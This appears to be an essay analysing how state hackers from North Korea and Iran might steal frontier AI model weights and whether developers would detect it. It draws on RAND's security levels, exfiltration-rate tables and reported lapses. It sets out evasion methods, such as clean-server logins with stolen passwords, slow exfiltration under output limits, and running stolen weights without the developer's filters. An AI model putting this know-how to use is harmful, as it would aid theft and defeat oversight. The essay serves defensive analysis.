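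The operators changed very little despite learning a lot about how researchers found them. After searching for "SkillMaster", the title of several of their fake recruitment sites, they renamed one site "SkillUp" within hours but left the old title on others. They also removed the record that connected another domain to its server. Milenkoski and colleagues saw no systematic effort to hide the rest.

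When service providers shut down the crews' sites, the crews quickly set up new ones with the same faults. Several new servers exposed their folders or logs. The logs identified more than 230 people who had responded to the fake job offers between January and March 2025.

The operators were more careful when choosing domains. They looked up names before buying them, probably to avoid any that researchers had already flagged. In one case they searched for a domain about eight minutes before registering it and kept checking it for six weeks. A spy team could use the same free service to check that a new server had no known history, which would make lists of old addresses much less useful to its victim.

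Milenkoski and colleagues suggest several reasons why the crews didn't fix more. Replacing a site may be cheaper than protecting it. The crews may also lack a central command that could order changes everywhere. And annual earnings quotas may lead each operator to protect his own sites but not his colleagues'.

These explanations have different implications for a more valuable target. If the crews are careless because servers are cheap, they might take more care when a single mistake could lose them access to a company that took months to get into. If they are careless because nobody has the authority to enforce better habits, they might stay careless even on an important job. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, though a state could avoid the problem by sending a different team.

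The crews have worked harder on getting malware past their victims. cyberwarrior76 counts roughly six substantial changes since late 2022 in how they deliver the malware, all built around a fake hiring process. The Hacker News' *Fake Coding Tests Deliver OtterCookie-Aligned Malware Hidden in SVG Flag Images* (2026) describes one version that hid malicious code in pictures of flags. *North Korean Hackers Deploy Blockchain-Based Tools in Expanding Global Cyber Campaign* (Mori, 2025) reports that North Korean hackers also began using blockchains to control their malware, as MuddyWater did.

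Hiding code in a picture helps the malware get past the victim, and moving commands to a blockchain makes them harder to cut off. Neither does much to hide who the operators are. This pattern makes sense for people with a quota, because a blocked attack costs them money but a researcher's article may not. It also weakens the argument from carelessness, since these operators have the strongest reason to fix the habits that would alert a victim.

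Spies may also try to steal what defenders know. In 2024 SentinelOne's researchers found malware from ScarCruft, a North Korean espionage group, that was probably meant for security professionals. They suspect that the group wanted companies' unpublished intelligence and defensive plans. With these, it could avoid leaving the traces defenders look for, while defenders still believed it didn't know about them.

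### Access that the thieves didn't use

The developer-scam crews often get into organizations that would interest a spy. According to cyberwarrior76, the operators whose servers Vangelis Stykas entered had extensive access to a children's hospital with health records on millions of people and to a company that held criminal records, but they took only cryptocurrency.

This is good evidence of what the crews wanted, but weaker evidence of how much they could have taken. Some of the organisations that Stykas named investigated and found that less was exposed than the headlines suggested. For example, a stolen password on a contractor's laptop might give access to only part of a hospital's network.

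Marcus Hutchins, who tracked HexagonalRodent for Expel, warns that the crypto teams keep their access to companies, so an espionage team could use it as soon as someone handed it over, cyberwarrior76 reports. The four governments behind the September advisory also warn that an infected developer can give WaterPlum a way into the developer's employer, "enabling espionage, intellectual property theft" and further movement through the company's network, according to The Hacker News.

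The developer doesn't have to work for a company the crew wants to target when it infects him. Greig (2026), in *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries*, describes a similar campaign in which hackers kept access to victims' computers in the hope that other technology firms would hire the victims. Starks (2026), in *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers*, reports that WaterPlum also often poses as an AI company. This could well attract engineers who later work for a real AI company.

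No public case shows a crypto crew handing its access to a company to a separate spy team. Bureaucratic rivalry could hinder such a handoff, particularly if WaterPlum answers to the munitions department while the best spies answer to military intelligence. But Clifford and colleagues write that Famous Chollima often supports other hacking units, and two units have shared FudModule. Andariel's mixed attacks also show that North Korean operators can use one victim for both money and secrets.

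A handover may not be necessary, because the munitions department oversees weapons production and has its own reasons to want technical secrets. Microsoft warns that North Korean IT workers may also use their jobs to collect sensitive material. In one case described in the advisory, a worker published a company's source code during a dispute over payment. Publishing the code drew attention to him, but he had evidently been able to copy it.

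### What a spy would inherit

A good reply to the handover argument is that a spy who takes over a careless crew's access also takes over the traces it left. The infected laptop may still be contacting a command server that security companies have listed. The victim may have saved records of the original break-in, and a researcher may be watching the crew's servers, as Stykas did for 22 months. Any of these could lead defenders to the new intruder, however careful he is.

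If he keeps sending commands through the crew's malware, an alert about its server can expose him too. If he takes only a stolen password and logs in from a clean server, he avoids most of that risk. The original infection could still expose him, because a company that finds it should cancel every password the malware might have copied. But the infection may be on a contractor's home computer, which the company doesn't monitor. After that first login, his chances depend mainly on his own habits and the company's defences.

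He also has to use the access before it stops working. Passwords expire, employees change jobs, and the crew may lose its access by trying to steal cryptocurrency from the same company. A careful service might reject such access for these reasons and find its own way in.

Having many possible victims partly makes up for the risk of detection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a spy service inherits access to 20 hospitals and has a 20 percent chance of going unnoticed at each. If the chances were independent, it would succeed at one or more about 99 percent of the time. The real figure would be lower because one exposed command server could reveal several of the intrusions. A service that wants the weights of one particular AI model can't spread its risk this way. If it inherits only one way into the developer's network, its chance remains 20 percent.

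## What stealing model weights quietly would require

A spy who gets into an AI developer's network still has to reach the systems that hold the weights, gather the files, copy them out, and then store and run the model somewhere else. The developer can watch the first three stages but sees almost nothing of the last. RAND (2024) lists 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in, and recommends defences against them.

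The table below takes lapses like those of North Korean and Iranian operators and places them in an imagined theft of weights.

| Stage | The developer could see | Only outsiders could see | Would probably surface later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the weights | Logins from a known hostile address, a new administrator account, a well-known hacking tool | The intruder's tools in an open directory, an engineer's password in infostealer data | A reused email address that leads to the operator's name |
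| Gathering the files | A copy nobody approved, an unusual account reading the weights | Messages about the job on a poorly secured server | Mistyped commands in a log that nobody read |
| Exfiltration | A long or large outgoing transfer, a destination on a list of hostile servers | The receiving server, if the operator left it open | The operator's real address in a relay's records |
| Storing and running the model | Almost nothing | The weights in an open directory, a known persona renting AI chips | Leaked office files, an attempt to sell the model |

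### Reaching the weights

An intruder often starts on an ordinary machine, such as an engineer's laptop. He doesn't know the network yet, so he has to find out which servers hold the weights and who can use them. This search gives a watchful developer some of its best chances to detect him. In Albania, for example, Iranian operators did several conspicuous things at this stage that good monitoring could have caught.

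RAND recommends that developers keep weights only on servers, not laptops. Staff who use the weights should also need a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in, so that a password stolen from a laptop would not be enough. The operator in Charming Kitten's training videos moved on when an account required a second proof of identity, but a team that wanted one particular model would presumably try harder.

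According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects this to become rarer. An intruder who infected such a laptop might find the weights already on it and could skip the search that was likely to expose him.

A developer can also plant a decoy, a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has a reason to use. Anyone who opens it sets off an alert. This could catch a careless intruder, since someone in a hurry is more likely to open the first promising file he finds. But RAND notes that many experts consider decoys ineffective.

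### Gathering the files

Stolen weight files may be encrypted and useless without a key. RAND advises developers to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a separate system that checks who is requesting them. A thief would then also need a key, or would have to reach the weights while they are decrypted for use on a server. A newer technique called confidential computing makes the second approach harder, because the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area and runs only code that the developer has approved. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly saw this as an important next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use with AI chips.

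Gathering the files also leaves traces in the developer's records, such as a request for a key or a new copy on an unexpected machine. RAND's stricter recommendations would make these traces easier to interpret, because any full copy made outside the rules would be either a theft or a serious breach of policy. Even authorised staff could not read the weights directly, except on an isolated network. No more than 20 people could make full copies, and each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

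Without such rules, the same activity may look normal. A server has to load the whole model whenever it starts, and RAND points out that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives its users full access to the weights. An alarm set to detect any terabyte-sized read of the weights would go off constantly during normal work, so the developer has to know which accounts and machines should be reading them.

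The thief also needs the model's architecture, the design that determines how the numbers fit together. Far more employees know the architecture than handle the weights, and its description is short enough to memorize. RAND adds that a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, so keeping it secret wouldn't make a stolen copy useless.

### How long a terabyte takes to copy

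A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, would take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if the developer stored each parameter in one byte. Copying the files over a connection that sends 100 million bits per second would take about 22 hours. At a tenth of that speed, it would take about nine days.

| Average outgoing rate | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 100 GB |
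|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 2 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 9 days |
| 0.12 Mbit/s, the average in the South Korean court theft | 25 months | 2.5 months |
| 0.013 Mbit/s, or 5 percent of 1 TB per year | 20 years | 2 years |

The last column is there because the full size of the files can mislead a defender. Models still perform decently when each weight is stored in only four bits, and parts of some models might be useful on their own. RAND therefore advises developers to plan as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

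The operator in the earlier hypothetical case, who copied weights between 10 and 30 March, would have needed an average of about 4.6 Mbit/s around the clock. A good home connection can sustain that rate, and the links into a large data centre are far faster, so network capacity would not limit a thief unless the developer restricted it.

Of the North Korean and Iranian thefts described so far, only the one from the court network was as large as this model. The email theft in Albania came to at most about 2 percent of a terabyte, and the theft from Qistas to about 7 percent. The average rate of 0.12 Mbit/s for the court theft assumes that the hackers copied the data evenly over 25 months. The court theft shows that such hackers can move enough data without the victim noticing, but it is only one case, and the victim was poorly protected.

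Mandiant reports median dwell times of 14 days for all intrusions and 122 days for espionage. A thief who started copying on his first day at 1 Mbit/s would have about 15 percent of the model after 14 days and all of it well before day 122. At 100 Mbit/s, he would finish within a day. In practice, he would first need time to reach the weights, and that time counts toward the dwell time too.

### What limits on outgoing data change

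Monitoring stops a theft only if someone recognises that the transfer is unauthorised and acts before it ends. A limit on how much data can leave the weight servers slows the thief even if no one notices him.

For research work, RAND suggests letting approved staff run any code on the weights in a secure environment that releases less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. One of its examples is a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out 1 TB would take about 285 years.

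A limit that applies only to each account would work less well. If each researcher could copy 1 gigabyte a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts, a thief with one stolen account would need 83 years to copy a terabyte. But a thief with all 50 accounts could copy 50 gigabytes a month and finish in 20 months, a rate far above 1 percent a year. A developer therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each person.

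At a higher level of security, RAND proposes using hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth, to restrict every connection out of the protected servers. It tentatively suggests a limit of 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a 1 TB model, that is about a tenth of the average rate in the court-network theft. At that limit, a full copy would take 20 years to steal, but a copy of the smaller size that RAND tells defenders to assume would take only two. Calculating the 5 percent from the smaller size would be safer.

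Limits that slow the copying also give outsiders more time to notice the thief's other mistakes and warn the developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders have a 10 percent chance in any three months of finding the thief's server and warning the developer. The chance that a warning comes in time is about 0.1 percent if he copies the weights in a day and about 57 percent if the copying takes two years. During a slow theft, hackers who leave servers open, reuse domains and carry on after being exposed would have many more opportunities to give themselves away.

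Output limits also restrict customers, who need data from the same servers. For 1 TB of weights, a limit of 5 percent a year allows about 1,600 characters of plain text per second, shared by everyone who uses that set of servers. That might be enough for one machine, but not for a data centre serving millions of people. RAND reports a heated debate among its experts. Some considered output limits an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work.

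### Why an office network is a weak comparison

Court employees open all kinds of documents and send data to many places, so normal activity on their network is hard to define. Servers that hold weights do far fewer things. They answer customers' requests, support a limited number of research tasks, and occasionally receive a new model. For its higher security levels, RAND recommends an alert whenever these servers do anything outside a short list of understood behaviours, a rule that would be impractical in an ordinary office.

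Part of a model may also be worthless to a thief, unlike part of a set of documents. The court hackers could still have read half the documents if someone had stopped them halfway. RAND thinks it unclear whether 1 percent of a model's weights would be of any real use, but warns that 25 percent might provide dangerous capabilities in some designs. Detecting a theft early enough could therefore save almost all of a model's value.

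Weight servers also differ from court filing systems in ways that favour a thief. Many must stay connected to the internet and constantly send out new material because customers use the model online, while a court filing system has no comparable need. Developers legitimately move full copies of the weights between data centres, and researchers want to experiment without asking permission each time.

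The long intrusions into government and company networks are therefore a reasonable guide to how long a hacker might last on a developer's office network, where he would probably start, but a poor one to how long he could keep copying from well-isolated weight servers. How well a particular developer has isolated those servers matters more than this comparison, and outsiders can rarely check it.

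### The five security levels

RAND defines its security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should be able to stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, uses the same five categories of attacker. The budgets and staff below are for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the operation | Examples of protection for the weights |
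|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, regular searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Few central copies, restricted ways to use them, automated monitoring |
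| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, alerts for any unfamiliar behaviour |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network or specialised secure hardware |

The categories describe operations, not countries, so one state can appear in several. A capable group's untargeted or low-priority work belongs in the second category. Many of North Korea's fake job tests probably fit there, since the crews infect whoever responds. A fake IT worker who gets hired is an insider and belongs in the third category.

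A planned attempt by either state's intelligence services to steal a particular model would more likely fall into the fourth category, which includes "many of the world's leading state-sponsored groups" and many foreign intelligence agencies. RAND cites an old allegation that North Korea spends roughly $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking. If that is close to right, a $10 million operation would cost North Korea at most 2.5 percent of a year's budget. A $1 billion operation, as in the fifth category, would exceed the whole budget, although the Bybit theft alone brought in more than $1 billion. The fifth category also requires expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, which North Korea couldn't simply buy.

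These definitions don't depend on how careful the attackers are. A state service that leaves its own servers unsecured could still assemble 100 people and spend a year on one company. Its carelessness might make the operation fail, but for planning a defence it still counts as a state service, not a criminal gang.

AI may also make the staff numbers less reliable, because if software does part of the work, ten people may be able to attempt what used to take many more. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes software that automates every step of an attack and has spread to every class of hacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals.

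The levels measure whether a developer could probably stop an attacker, not whether it would notice one. A developer at SL3 might fail to keep a state intelligence service out and still catch it copying the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about what the higher levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

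### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently confirm the report.

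Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation because many of the most important protections, such as limits on output and the list of people who can copy weights, are invisible from outside, and a company has good reason not to advertise them. Reviewers without access could easily miss a strong defence, but they could also miss an unguarded copy on a researcher's machine, so the true security level might be higher or lower than they estimated.

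Anthropic's own risk report supports part of the criticism. The company published the 186-page document on 14 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described two threats as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Faisal writes that Anthropic also said no frontier developer met the necessary standard.

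That admission covers only some of the attacks that North Korea and Iran might attempt. Anthropic may well be able to stop operators who use stolen passwords and well-known tools instead of unknown flaws. But Lazarus has used a previously unknown Windows flaw to shut off security monitoring, and North Korea places workers inside foreign companies under false identities. RAND lists such placements among its 38 attacks. It also warns that SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, so a company just short of SL3 may lack some of the protections that would stop a fake employee.

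Reaching a higher level of security would slow research. Rosen said the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can reach, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, wants the government to require AI companies to do much more. A developer that acts alone is delayed while its competitors carry on, which is a good argument for requiring the same of every developer.

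An incident from spring 2026 shows that people can misuse a developer's model for weeks before the developer finds out. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model over the internet, and reached Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company in April. Anthropic then shut it off within 90 minutes.

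The contractors could send questions to the model but didn't take its weights or enter Anthropic's core network. Weight servers presumably have closer monitoring than contractors' accounts, so the delay doesn't measure how long a weight theft would last. But it shows that a company able to respond within hours may still depend on someone else to tell it something is wrong.

### How close North Korean hackers have come

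North Korean hackers have compromised software that AI companies use. In March 2026 they put malware into Axios, a popular JavaScript library for sending web requests. OpenAI said that an automated process for signing its Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious version. The process had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. The company concluded that the hackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it as a precaution. It found no evidence that they had accessed users' data or its intellectual property.

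In June 2026, another compromise attributed to North Korean hackers affected packages belonging to Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents. Mastra's users are developers who work with AI models, so compromising it reaches them more selectively than compromising a general library like Axios. But most of these developers build products on other companies' models and don't have a frontier model's weights to steal.

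A malicious library can run on a developer's machine even if no one there opens a suspicious email or accepts a fake job offer. It may then find passwords and keys that lead further into the company. In OpenAI's case, the malicious library ran on a system for signing applications, and nothing public suggests that this system could reach the weights. A foothold like this begins the first stage of a weight theft, and a developer's internal barriers matter in the stages that follow.

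Keeping such libraries away from the weights is difficult. At SL4, RAND wants only approved software on machines with access to the weights. It expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. A developer would have to put a lot of effort into securing those platforms or build its own replacements.

No theft of a frontier model's weights by North Korea or Iran has been publicly confirmed. This is some, though not strong, evidence that neither has managed it, because such a theft could leak but might also stay secret. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

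The known leaks of model weights were public. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model that spread online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. People learned of these leaks because copies were circulating, and a spy service would have no reason to circulate its copy.

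### Storing and running the model

A terabyte fits on an ordinary portable drive. Running the model takes more equipment, because the chips have to hold the weights in their own fast memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 13 of them just to hold the weights in this example, and computation needs additional memory. Thirteen H100s cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which either state could afford. Serving millions of users would take far more chips, but a hacking unit wouldn't need to do that.

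A group that couldn't buy the chips might rent them under a fake identity, as Iranian and North Korean operators already do with ordinary servers. The rental company would see a name, a payment and an internet address, any of which the operator might have used before. It would have no particular reason to examine the customer's files. If the operator also left the storage server open, a researcher could find the weights there, but by then the operator could have made other copies.

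The thief would get the model without the developer's outer safeguards, such as filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into and comes out of the model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but the company put more filters around Fable 5 to block dangerous requests and released Mythos 5 only by invitation. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5. The model might still refuse some requests because of its training, but the thief could keep trying without the developer closing his account.

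### Whether using or selling the model would expose the theft

If a hacking unit used the stolen model privately, the model's developer would have very little to notice, because the developer would receive no prompts and have no account to investigate.

Victims might notice that the group's malware or phishing had improved, but they would have trouble connecting this with a theft. The group could have hired better programmers or downloaded a capable free model. The same commentary describes one such model, GLM 5.3, as equal to Mythos 5. That seems too generous, but even a somewhat weaker free model could explain the improvement. Free models also reduce the reward for stealing a closed one, although a state might still want the best closed models for their lead over free ones.

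Selling access to the model would be riskier. Customers would talk about it, and the developer might recognise patterns typical of its model in the answers. Similar answers would not prove theft, because a company can train its own model to imitate another's outputs (distillation). The developer could ask both models many odd questions and look for answers that match too closely for distillation to explain. But the developer would first have to suspect the service, and the seller could change the model's behaviour with further training.

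A thief who sold the files themselves would have to convince buyers that they were genuine, probably by letting them test the model. Each buyer could resell the copy, report the seller or be working for the police. A thief who demanded a ransom would immediately alert the developer. North Korean teams that steal for money might therefore reveal a theft that spies would keep quiet, but only after they had the weights.

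If the thieves published the weights, the developer could confirm the theft by comparing the files with its own. Sharing the weights with an allied government would be much harder to detect, but it would involve more people, computers and messages from which information could leak, as files from OilRig and Charming Kitten did. Those leaks exposed work that was months or years old, so by the time a developer learned of a theft this way, the stolen model might no longer be among the best.

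### What late discovery is still worth

The developer can't get a copied model back, but finding out after three months is still much better than never finding out.

The most practical benefit of detecting a theft, even months later, is protecting the next model. By mid-August 2026, Anthropic had already developed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, SiliconANGLE reports. A thief who had taken Mythos 5 and kept his access could steal its successor too. If the developer found him before then, it could remove him, replace its keys and rebuild the systems he had used. He would still have the older copy, but it would lose value as better models appeared.

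Late discovery of a theft also helps defenders, who would otherwise wrongly assume that attackers don't have the model. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from general release because of its hacking ability, and started Project Glasswing to help secure critical software. This gives defenders a head start only while attackers don't have the model. If a theft went unnoticed, the developer and the project's participants would keep relying on a head start they no longer had. If the developer learned of the theft, it could tell participants to fix their most serious flaws immediately, and use its own copy to work out which attacks the thief's copy would make easier.

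Attribution is more useful after the theft than during it. The best response to a criminal who wants to sell the weights differs from the best response to a spy service that will keep them. Investigators might be able to tell which they are dealing with from a server or email address that the operator reused. The same clue could even lead police to a rented server before the thief has moved the files elsewhere. Police could seize the machine, but they could never be sure that it held the only copy.

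All of this depends on records surviving until someone looks at them. A developer that kept its logs for only 90 days, as many organisations do, and discovered a theft after a year might not be able to tell which models the thief had reached, or whether he had copied all of the weights or a useless part, and would have to assume that he had them all. RAND recommends that developers at SL2 and above record every use of the weights in a log that nobody can edit. If the developer kept those records for several years, it could at least establish what it had lost.
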